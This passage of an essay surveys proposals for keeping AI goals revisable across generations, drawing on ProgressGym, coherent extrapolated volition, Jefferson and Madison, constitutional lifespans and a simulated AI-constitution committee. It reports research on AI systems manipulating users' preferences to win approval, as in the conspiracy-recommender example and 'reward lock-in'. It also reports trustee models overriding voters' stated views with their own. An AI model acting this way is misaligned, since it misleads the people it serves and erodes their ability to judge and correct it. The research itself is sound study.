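| History A | 100 | 100 | 4 | 68 | 22 |
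| History B | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 24 |

A wins a majority vote by two to one and also wins on the average score. Adding the square roots of the scores gives low scores more weight, and B wins. Hibbard discusses building in the ideas of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off, and the last column shows a simple way a designer might move toward that priority.

A designer also has to decide which generation scores each possible future. If each future's own inhabitants scored it, the system could do well by making them easy to please. Hibbard avoids this with a function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so people today could give a low score to a future full of contented, manipulated people. But the values of people today become outdated, so Hibbard also considers systems that adapt as humanity's values evolve. Each update brings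 back part of the original problem, because the system may have influenced the people it is now learning from.

Hibbard calls his design "collectivist and intrusive", which goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts it because he thinks a libertarian approach would lead powerful AI systems to compete with one another, which might be more dangerous. He also argues that developers of advanced AI represent the interests of all future humans and should be open about what they are doing.

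### ProgressGym: nine centuries of values

In 2024 Qiu and colleagues, at Peking University and Cornell, turned part of this idea into a test. They treat human values as a hidden state that changes over time. An AI system can only infer this state from people's answers to its questions, and it adjusts its own values accordingly. What it tells people may affect their later values.

ProgressGym uses language models as stand-ins for people from past centuries, who can't be interviewed. It divides 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 by century and trains two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on each of the nine parts, producing 18 models. It then measures each model's values on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty and fairness, using the model's answers to several thousand moral questions.

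The simplest way to keep an AI system current with people's preferences is to retrain it each century on the preferences of a stand-in for that century's people. The alternative is to project preferences forward and train on the projection. Suppose people preferred the second of two answers last century (−1) and the first this century (+1). A straight line through those points gives +3 for the next century, so the system trains on the preference for the first answer three times. A more elaborate method fits a curve and projects two centuries ahead.

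ProgressGym sets three tasks. The scores add up how similar two sets of values are at each step:

| Task | What the AI system has to do | Best score | Winning method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | Match each century's values as they arrive | 7.03 out of 8 | Retraining without a forecast |
| Predict | Come close to the values of later centuries as well | 31.68 out of 45 | Retraining without a forecast |
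| Co-evolve | Influence the human stand-in while keeping its values on history's course | 38.96 out of 45 | Curve, two centuries ahead |

The method that scored best on the prediction task did not use forecasting. Forecasting helped when the researchers trained with a separate reward model, where the curve scored 29.5 and retraining alone scored 23.3. But both scores were lower than those of a simpler training method that learns directly from comparisons. On the third task, the curve beat the best method without a forecast by only 0.3 points. Some forecasting runs failed completely because repeated training left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues reasonably call the results exploratory.

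The models representing past centuries may be the larger problem. On some dimensions, their values were very similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest basic morality has been fairly stable, but they admit the models are limited in how well they reflect historical trends. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and the researchers had another modern model clean the old documents and put them into modern English before training. Some present-day attitudes probably got in at both stages. More than 99% of the documents were in English, so the "millennium of moral progress" in the paper's subtitle mostly covers writing in that language.

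Projecting a trend also can't produce a moral idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues accept that new concepts seem to have driven much past progress, and suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy.

### What happens when the model of people's values is out of date

Later work has moved from historical texts to simplified mathematical models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. Each assistant gradually updates an estimate of its user's values. Meanwhile, the user learns from experience, imitates neighbours, and drifts towards the assistant's estimate, which reflects the user's past values.

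For a single person with no neighbours, and ignoring random changes, their rules imply that the person ends up behind the times by

gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how fast conditions change, w is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, the gap is 0.1. With a fairly influential assistant (α = 0.2) that updates slowly (λ = 0.05), the gap is 0.5. If the same assistant updates ten times faster (λ = 0.5), the gap falls to 0.14.

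Tomašev and colleagues conclude that aligning AI to a fixed picture of people risks value lock-in, and that adaptive alignment may reduce this risk. They also describe a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both they and the assistant are out of date.

This supports frequent updating more than extrapolation. The simulation assumes that the best values at each moment are those that work best in the surrounding society. In a society built on slavery, these might include accepting slavery. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. So their model can show when people lag behind change, but not whether the change is good.

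### What long-term weighting did to votes

How would an extrapolating system treat someone whose stated views it thinks mistaken? The trustee votes in *From Delegates to Trustees*, the October 2025 study with invented American voters, give some indication. Besides the method with six five-year periods, Fulay and colleagues used a simpler one with two scores for each option:

U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score)

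One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. The two votes tie when the designer weights the short and long term equally (α = 0.5). If the long term gets any more weight, the trustee votes yes, against Maria's stated politics.

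The models voted on 15 policies. Ten were contested: the minimum wage, abortion, race and gender in hiring, universal healthcare, sex education, eating less meat, immigration, prison terms for violent crime, state pensions and housing for homeless people. Experts largely agree on the other five, which covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, tariffs, fluoride in water and vaccination for schoolchildren. The researchers also wrote an opposite version of each proposal to check whether a model's vote depended on the wording.

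On the five consensus policies, long-term weighting raised Claude Sonnet's agreement with experts by 17 percentage points and Claude Haiku's by four. GPT-4o mini's agreement fell on average. Acting as a trustee on behalf of nearly every voter, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs, then voted to keep them low when the question was reversed. Because these votes contradict each other, the model cannot have been detecting anyone's long-term interests.

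On the contested policies, the drift towards the models' own opinions varied widely between groups. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's default position 19% of the time under delegates and almost 62% under trustees. For Democrats the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, while for voters earning under $50,000 it rose from 54% to 76%. The trustees mostly changed the votes of people who disagreed with the model to begin with.

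A supporter of extrapolation can fairly reply that Yudkowsky proposed inferring what Maria would endorse after learning more and thinking it over, whereas the models estimated what would benefit her. She might understand that universal healthcare would help her parents and still oppose it on principle, and her extrapolated volition would have to take that principle into account. But the results of a better method would be just as hard to check. If a system concludes that Maria would agree with it after reflection, neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether it has extrapolated her values or substituted its own.

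### When extrapolations diverge

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect more agreement than we see now. Some disputes rest on errors of fact or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

But he doesn't guarantee agreement, and he concedes that the result could be terrible, since perhaps 80% of extrapolated humanity would be selfish and would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

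The later account adds a safeguard in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors could accept or reject everyone's extrapolated volition, but not edit it. After a rejection, the system would run the extrapolation again without the parts of people that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If the contributors' volition rejected that result too, the system would shut down. A veto is less dangerous than full control, but this one gives the contributors a special say, which Yudkowsky originally aimed to avoid.

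The rule for settling conflicts can also go badly wrong. One option is to have imaginary delegates bargain with one another, and to make a random delegate dictator if the talks fail. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If talks fail, the other 99% can expect

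0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Under the random-dictator rule, the other 99% face a prospect slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the cruel 1% every resource in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the rule, and added that people who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, are not reliable enough to carry out the proposal.

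Leaving contested matters alone seems safer, and it works for matters of taste such as pizza, but less well for abortion or the treatment of animals. A powerful system that does nothing about those issues still leaves somebody's preferred rules in force.

### Telling progress from change

ProgressGym rewards systems for moving closer to the values of later centuries, whatever those values were. Qiu and colleagues designed it this way to avoid assuming which direction counts as progress. But this means that a system that anticipated a rise in persecution would score as well as one that anticipated the abolition of slavery.

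Arbital makes the same point in general terms: "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." It proposes counting only certain kinds of change, such as those people would make after learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding themselves better. This has an advantage over extending a trend, because a slide into persecution that depended on false beliefs about a minority wouldn't count. But it assumes that the designers have picked the right kinds of change. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard.

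People also can't check the result just by looking at it. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, so we couldn't tell from our horror whether the extrapolation had failed. He considers appointing a tolerant "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would limit the temptation to adjust the future to the judge's taste, but the judge would still be a person of their own time.

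### A mandate that nobody can withdraw

When a system acts on what it infers a person would want if they knew more, that person can't dismiss their extrapolated self the way voters can dismiss a representative who misjudges them, as happened to Burke at Bristol. If the person protests, the system can treat the protest as another view they would change if they knew more.

Yudkowsky sees the danger in humans acting on what they think other people would come to want. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's objections. He thinks AI systems need different rules, because granting a dangerous wish to someone who won't listen to warnings could amount to murder. He says that arguing with your own extrapolated volition would be silly, but adds that it has no moral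 authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that if people wouldn't want the system to act on their extrapolated wishes, the extrapolation will show this, and the system will replace itself or shut down. He wrote on a mailing list that extrapolated humankind might change the procedure, or choose to write something other than a friendly AI. He also expects direct voting to take over gradually as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until the programmers set the system irrevocably in motion, they or a Last Judge could still switch it off.

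Every exit except the off switch depends on the extrapolation being accurate. If it is wrong about Fred, it will probably also be wrong about whether Fred wants to leave. The off switch doesn't help people born after the launch. They would live under a mandate inferred from their ancestors, and could change it only if the system inferred from its model of those ancestors, or of them, that they should.

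A more modest version of this view would keep Yudkowsky's preference for warnings over commands. A developer could ask a model which clauses of a specification people would probably regret if they knew more, and have it give reasons that anyone can check. People who can be removed from office would then review those reasons and make the decision.

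## The view that each generation should be able to revise the goals

If a system's goals expired after a fixed time, people born after its launch could choose new ones without first convincing the system that their ancestors would have wanted a change. In a September 1789 letter, published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that laws and constitutions should have expiry dates because one generation has no right to bind another.

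### Why Jefferson chose 19 years

Jefferson claims that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and keep what it produces without owning it. If a landowner had a natural right to pledge his land, he could spend several generations' income during his own life. When he dies, his children or creditors get the land only because society has made rules about inheritance. No larger society exists to make such rules when a whole generation gives way to the next, so Jefferson concludes that generations relate to one another as independent nations do.

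To work out how long a generation can bind itself, Jefferson first imagines that everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies at 55. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he sets the limit at the point when most of the adults alive at the start have died. He uses the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to model a country with that many births a year. It would have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. People live longer now, so the same calculation for a rich country would probably give more than 30 years.

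Jefferson thought that every constitution and law lapses after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He argued that letting a later generation repeal the laws it dislikes would be just as good only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, he said, people can't assemble themselves, representation is unequal, factions and bribery distort legislatures, and every proposal has to pass several checks.

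His point about repeal applies to AI specifications too. A developer can say that its text is open to change, but anyone who wants a change still needs the developer's agreement. If the text had an expiry date, the people who wanted to keep it would have to make their case.

### Madison's reply

Madison answered in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He liked the idea but doubted it was compatible with "the course of human affairs". He thought a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each deadline would encourage new factions. If the country failed to agree in time, it might have no government.

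Madison also thought the living owe something to the dead, because nature gives them the earth only in its natural state and earlier people made the improvements. If one generation borrows to repel an invasion, its grandchildren benefit too, so they can fairly help repay the debt. Madison's test is whether the burdens passed on exceed the benefits passed on with them.

Madison had practical objections to letting ordinary laws expire. Most property rights depend on them, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over the new rules. Jefferson had argued that obstacles can stop a legislature from repealing a bad law, and Madison replied that the same obstacles could stop it from renewing a good one.

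Madison instead relied on tacit consent, meaning that people accept established laws if they don't object. Without it, he argued, nobody who came of age would be bound by a majority decision, and society would need everyone's express agreement again whenever new members joined. Still, he said he would be pleased to see Jefferson's principle recognised as a "salutary curb" on the burdens that the living impose on their successors.

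The worry about a gap in government also applies to long-lived AI systems, and the problem may be worse, because a trained model, unlike a lapsed law, keeps acting on what it has learned until someone retrains it or switches it off. The argument from inherited benefits is weaker for AI. It could justify asking later people to pay for the data centres they use, but it gives them little reason to keep the founders' moral views. The argument from tacit consent is weaker still, because silence shows consent only if people could have objected and changed the outcome.

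### How long constitutions have lasted

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), the political scientists Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. The researchers estimated that half would last no more than 18 years and that only 19% would reach 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa.

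Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan of a constitution at 19 years, and its *Conclusion* calls Jefferson's figure "uncannily prescient". The match is probably a coincidence, since Jefferson based his number on how long adults lived, and most constitutions ended for other reasons, such as coups and ambitious presidents.

The most important finding for a specification is that constitutions that were fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those that were fairly hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution's rules made amendment, with other conditions held at their average. They did not simply count amendments, because the unrest that leads a country to amend its constitution may also lead it to replace it. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a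 later paper by Ginsburg and Melton, which attributes the 200-year life of Norway's constitution mainly to how easy it is to change. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted even 100 years.

Flexibility also helps people who want more power. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had term limits amended so that they could run again. Those constitutions survived partly because they were changed to allow this. Similarly, a company that can easily rewrite its AI constitution could remove the limits on its own power, and the document would still look durable.

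Elkins and colleagues side more with Madison. Apart from France, they found few stable democracies that had repeatedly replaced their constitutions, though they don't claim that replacement causes instability. They also compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, and of 0.98 between an amended constitution and its earlier version. These findings favour making a specification easy to amend in parts, and keeping full expiry for the few decisions that would otherwise become very hard to reverse.

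### Expiry dates for AI goals

Suppose the town with the groundwater system gives the system's goals a ten-year term. If residents agree on new goals in time, engineers retrain it. If they don't, the system pumps only what households need and makes no other decisions until they agree. This deals with Madison's fear of a gap, but residents who prefer slow pumping can get most of what they want by blocking any agreement. The town would therefore have to negotiate the fallback as carefully as the goals.

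Nineteen years is too long a term for most AI systems' goals, given how often OpenAI already revises its Model Spec. The right term depends more on how soon a system becomes too important to replace than on how long people live. A system that runs a town's pumps might become that important within a few years.

Expiry dates could also apply to the institutions that govern AI. In August 2025 William MacAskill, the philosopher who proposed age-weighted voting, suggested in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that new global governance arrangements be explicitly temporary. This is one of several ways it lists to avoid committing civilisation to one path too soon. Others include preventing an autocracy after AGI arrives, delaying decisions about who governs space, and slowing down an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. A temporary treaty would probably be easier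 to sign, since governments would risk less by agreeing. It would also give every signatory a chance to leave when it expired.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

The wider aim behind these suggestions is what MacAskill calls viatopia. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term for a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards something close to the best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would probably have a very low risk of existential catastrophe, let many moral views flourish side by side, keep many futures open, and make major decisions thoughtfully. In a January 2026 essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he complained that almost nobody has a positive vision of life after AI far surpasses people. Forethought's version of the essay describes viatopia as "a waystation rather than a final destination".

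MacAskill illustrates the stakes with a calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but its future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, though nobody can measure the 10% figure. If they are roughly right, settling early for mediocre goals would lose most of what the future could offer. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so it would be a mistake to commit to a particular vision now.

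The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. People would first make the world reasonably safe, then deliberate, perhaps for a very long time, before making choices they couldn't undo. The philosopher and the politician could keep arguing about what AI systems should ultimately aim for while the systems followed interim goals.

Postponing irreversible choices is difficult because someone has to stop impatient people from making them early. A body strong enough to prevent every such choice, everywhere, would need much of the dominance that could make value lock-in feasible. Giving its powers an expiry date would help only if others could enforce the date. The interim goals would also govern people's lives while they waited, and a generation that lived and died during the reflection might never get the better goals it was waiting for.

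### Keeping the losing side's text

A more practical proposal comes from *Living constitutions* (November 2026), in which Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark describe how a country could maintain a constitution for its own national AI model. They think a constitution has to respond to disagreement between people alive now as well as to changes over time. The two are connected because a later revision often adopts a view that loses today.

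They would therefore give every provision one of three labels:

- Settled: people have deliberated and nobody has a serious objection left. Human rights and hard limits on the system start out in this category.
- Contested: a disagreement in good faith has survived deliberation. The document contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why.
- Underdetermined: the document deliberately leaves the matter open. For example, it might tell a model to obey local law without trying to settle conflicts between different countries' laws.

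Anyone who proposes labelling a provision as contested must show that better information wouldn't end the disagreement, that the disagreement divides groups and not just individuals, and that it is about values rather than facts. The same body writes the main and minority versions of the provision, because a separate body might write the minority's text badly. At regular reviews, a contested provision can become settled, or a minority version can become the main one.

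Beltoft and colleagues compare the minority text to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. With a written alternative, revision takes less work and unfairness is easier to detect. If one group's views end up in the minority text at every revision, anyone can see the pattern. Later generations could also read what their predecessors had considered and rejected.

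When a provision is contested, a model could explain the range of views, follow the main version unless a particular setting calls for another, or leave the decision to a human. Beltoft and colleagues don't choose between these options. That leaves a lot of power with whoever deploys the model, because a minority text is only a record if no model ever follows it.

They find that Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is harder to revise section by section than the 2023 version, and that it relies more on the company's own arguments and less on outside sources. They call this trend "troubling". That may be too harsh, since Anthropic now gives reasons for its rules, and later readers can dispute those reasons.

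### Testing the process against bad actors

Open revision could let people sabotage the document. Beltoft and colleagues tested how much sabotage the process could withstand by simulating 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, half of them the model's developers and half citizens drawn by lot. In each of 100 rounds, about 20 citizens proposed provisions and others asked the committee to label existing ones as contested. The committee could handle 20 items a round, and approving an item required the votes of at least half its members.

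Honest committee members recognised harmful proposals 85% of the time. Bad members voted for harmful proposals, and against harmless ones, 95% of the time. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless, and the process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs passed.

| Attack | What bad actors among the citizens do | Largest share of bad actors tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
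| Capture | Propose harmful provisions | 55% |
| Mixed | Half use capture and half use dilution | 65% |
| Dilution | Flood the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |

Capture did more damage to the text than dilution. When every citizen was a bad actor using capture, only 2% of the adopted provisions were harmless in the typical run, compared with 77% under dilution. Dilution mainly caused delay, and fewer good proposals were adopted in time.

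Average results understated the risk. With 60% bad actors using capture, 98% of provisions were harmless in the typical run, but more than a quarter of runs failed. Chance probably explains much of this gap. The simulation drew the committee once and kept it for all 100 rounds, so an unlucky draw could do damage throughout. Drawing new members regularly should make a long stretch of bad luck less likely.

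The thresholds depend on the simulation's assumption that every developer is honest. Even if 60% of citizens are bad actors, an average committee has only 15 bad members out of 50. By the simulation's voting figures, a harmful proposal would get about 19 or 20 votes, short of the 25 it needs. If citizens held all 50 seats, there would be about 30 bad members and the proposal would get about 31 or 32 votes.

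If all 25 developers were dishonest and every citizen were honest, the same figures would give a harmful proposal 27 or 28 votes on average and a harmless one only 22 or 23. The committee would usually adopt the harmful proposal and reject the harmless one. Beltoft and colleagues did not report a run with dishonest developers, so anyone who is mainly worried about the company can't take reassurance from their results.

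They varied the number of developer seats. When at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors using the mixed attack, the typical share of harmless provisions was zero if developers held none or a quarter of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 100% if they held three-quarters. They acknowledge that giving developers three-quarters of the seats would reduce citizens' real power. It would also make the committee's safety depend on how far the public can trust the developers.

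Even with no bad actors, the simulated process fell behind. At the end, an average of 465 items were still waiting, about 23 rounds of work, and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the document. The backlog grew because 20 new proposals a round already used up the committee's capacity, and every request to label a provision added more work. If a round lasted a month, a new proposal would wait nearly two years. Expiry dates on individual provisions would add still more work, a modern version of Madison's worry about renewal. A real committee could meet more often or combine similar proposals, but the simulation didn't include either.

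### When the system shapes the people who judge it

Even an honest committee that keeps up with its work would not solve Baumann's Red and Blue problem, in which people approve of a system because it has shaped what they want. They would not want to change its goals, even though they had full formal power to do so.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how ordinary training can encourage AI systems to change people's preferences. Standard methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. In the paper's model, preferences can change, and the system's actions can influence them. In one example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

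Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted he scores each later one at +100. Over three videos the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment does better by converting him, even if nobody programs it to manipulate him.

Using only Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him that way and try to pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They point out that retraining the system from time to time may not help, since Bob would ask for more of the same. This challenges the idea that regular revision prevents value lock-in.

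They compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and found a weakness in each:

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on the system helping people to improve on that |
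| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, with no regard for later effects | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person, such as an extrapolated one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person might become, each of whom must be no worse off than if the system did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

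Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to a whole society's changing preferences. Applied to a society, the first rule resembles Jefferson's principle, because each generation judges the system during its own time. The rule would also have the flaw Hibbard tried to avoid, because a system could gain by making later generations easy to please. This incentive would be weaker if developers trained each new model only on short tasks, but people would still learn from using it.

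Carroll and colleagues use these small invented examples to show that each rule can fail, and they don't estimate how often it would. They also note that some influence is good. A student who hated mathematics but comes to love it because of an AI tutor hasn't been wronged.

### Evidence for a feedback loop

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that something like this happens to groups. Qiu also led the ProgressGym project. The paper suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the same people, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

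Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a number of people, all trying to estimate some unknown quantity. The people make their own imperfect measurements and also listen to the adviser, which learns only from them. The group ends up confident in a wrong answer if

(number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

Trust of 1 means giving someone else's stated belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, the group fails to find the truth once both kinds of trust rise above 0.1. If the AI's trust is 0.2 and people's trust is 0.04, multiplying the two by the number of people gives 0.8, and the group eventually finds the truth. If people's trust rises to 0.06, the product is 1.2 and it doesn't. The result holds only if nobody corrects for the double counting. People also tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so the formula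 doesn't mean that a system with a million users must mislead them all.

Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had learned its views from them. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, opinion moved close to one extreme. On one topic, the group began divided and was almost unanimous after 200 rounds. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topic, so the agreement isn't very surprising.

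The third test used about 838,000 real conversations from 167,000 users of a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and early 2024. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. They expected variety to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever the site switched to a model with newer training data.

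The results were mixed. Variety in these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend did turn downwards after all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. Other things may have changed at the same time, and they say they don't know why the drops happened.

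Another limit is that the study measures only how varied people's topics are, and people can talk about fewer topics without agreeing more about any of them. The study is therefore an early warning that conversation may be becoming less varied, but only weak evidence that AI is narrowing people's values. The objection about influence rests mainly on reasoning about the feedback loop.

### Possible safeguards

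Developers could stop treating feedback as independent of their models. In the formula above, a system that gives less weight to opinions it may have shaped is less likely to mislead the group. But it also responds more slowly when people really do change their minds, which defeats part of the purpose of revision. It would be better to add information from outside the feedback loop, such as experiments, fact-checking and the views of people who rarely use the system.

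Finding out whether a system has changed people's values requires a comparison group. Qiu and colleagues want AI companies to run long-term randomised trials, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers. Such trials need to start early, because once everyone has grown up with a system, there is no one to compare them with to learn what people would have thought without it.

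A society could also write down its objections before a system becomes influential. Minority texts of the kind Beltoft and colleagues propose would suit this well, because people in 2060 could compare their own views with arguments from before the system existed. The committee that reviews the text could hold some meetings without AI help and use independent sources for its research.

The strictest of Carroll and colleagues' rules, under which no version of a person may end up worse off, is too cautious for everyday use but makes more sense for changes that would be hard to undo. For example, a proposal to stop future retraining might need approval in a vote today and in a second vote 20 years later, after the system's influence has had time to show. Most other changes would need only an ordinary vote.

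That arrangement serves the purpose of Jefferson's principle, even though it seems to violate it by limiting what each generation can do. Jefferson wanted to stop past generations from binding the living, and a generation that made its own goals permanent would bind its successors in the same way. Thompson's trustees would be well suited to guard this restriction, because their job is to protect later people's ability to decide.

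## Whether participation confers authority that existing institutions lack

A rule that lets each generation revise an AI system's goals must also specify who may revise them. Most countries already make binding decisions through legislatures and courts, and voters can remove a government they dislike. Supporters of assemblies and public votes on AI therefore have to show that participation adds authority these institutions lack.

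The dispute is about legitimacy, which gives people a reason to accept a decision's authority even when they disagree with it. A good text can lack it. If a stranger sent a family some wise household rules, the family might adopt them but would have no duty to.

### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. One of his arguments is that AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation. One could support this by arguing that governments must justify their power because they can force people to obey, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually stop using it.

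He also thinks participation duplicates the work of existing institutions and uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. An assembly of 100 people that meets for ten days takes 1,000 days of their time in total. OpenAI revises its Model Spec often, and people with young children or two jobs could hardly attend an assembly for every revision.

Another objection is that broad participation is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks things too. Finally, Himmelreich considers participation the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. If an employer's AI system rejects disabled applicants, for example, they probably need a right to challenge the decision and claim compensation more than a seat at a workshop.

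He would instead make administrative and executive bodies more democratic. For him, the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". A regulator that must publish its reasons, hear objections and answer to elected politicians would fit this approach.

The objection about legitimation is much weaker for a long-lived system that people can't avoid. Residents of the town with the groundwater system can't switch to another aquifer. The objection that participation duplicates existing institutions depends on whether those institutions use their powers, and so far the companies write the main documents. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. But Himmelreich's point about cost still holds, and it is a reason to save assemblies for a few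 important decisions.

### Models that follow the law

If legislatures already have authority, developers could draw on it by training models to follow the law, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues proposed in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026). They argue that laws in a democracy ideally come from transparent and accountable processes that a political community recognises as legitimate, which isn't true of a company's specification.

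A legally aligned model would follow the rules that bind a human doing the same job, whether or not those rules currently apply to AI systems. It wouldn't make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, for example, and it would respect copyright when building a website.

If a specification requires a long-lived system to obey the law in force, and the system works from an up-to-date record of the law, a parliament in 2060 can change the system's behaviour by passing an act, without the developer's agreement. That is attractive, and it comes close to what Jefferson wanted. But anyone who captured the parliament would also gain control of the system.

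Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum that other methods should build on. The law permits plenty of behaviour that people might not want from an AI system. Telling a friend a comforting lie is usually legal, but under Anthropic's constitution Claude should avoid even white lies.

The law also leaves a lot to interpretation. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares models to judges, who extend past decisions to cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. It adds that a judge's values matter more when a case differs from earlier ones. A developer who trains a model to follow the law must still choose a method of interpretation, and so keeps some of the discretion the proposal was supposed to transfer to lawmakers.

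### Keeping elections and markets

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib defend existing institutions over a far longer period, arguing that markets and democratic government are the best way to manage even a future with transformative AI and settlements in space. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial societies but didn't foresee how well markets and democratic governments would respond.

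One paper examines five arguments for democracy. It predicts that the argument that voting pools information will weaken, because technology will make individual predictions more accurate. It argues that the other four hold up, including that democracy lets the rich make credible promises to share wealth, which lowers the risk of revolution, and that it helps groups with different values to compromise.

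Democracy also rewards leaders for providing things that benefit everyone. Suppose a country has 1,000 residents and 1,000 units of revenue, and could spend all of it on clean air worth 5 units to each resident. An autocrat who needs only ten supporters can instead pay each of them 100 units, which they will prefer. A democratic leader who needs 501 supporters can pay each only about 2 units, so providing clean air is a better way to win their support.

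The same reasoning counts against leaving an AI specification to a chief executive, who mainly has to please a board and some large investors. But it supports elections more than assemblies chosen by lot, whose members have no voters to please.

For a long-lived system, error correction is probably the most important of the five arguments. Voters can correct errors without knowing which goals are best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and dismiss whoever is in charge. They can't do this with an assembly that delivers a text and then disbands, because nobody is left to dismiss.

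Goldstein and Salib also point out that the usual argument for value lock-in assumes a single dominant institution. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to stop one from forming. This makes lock-in seem less likely in stable democracies, though such an institution might arise in an autocracy or in a democracy that is already failing.

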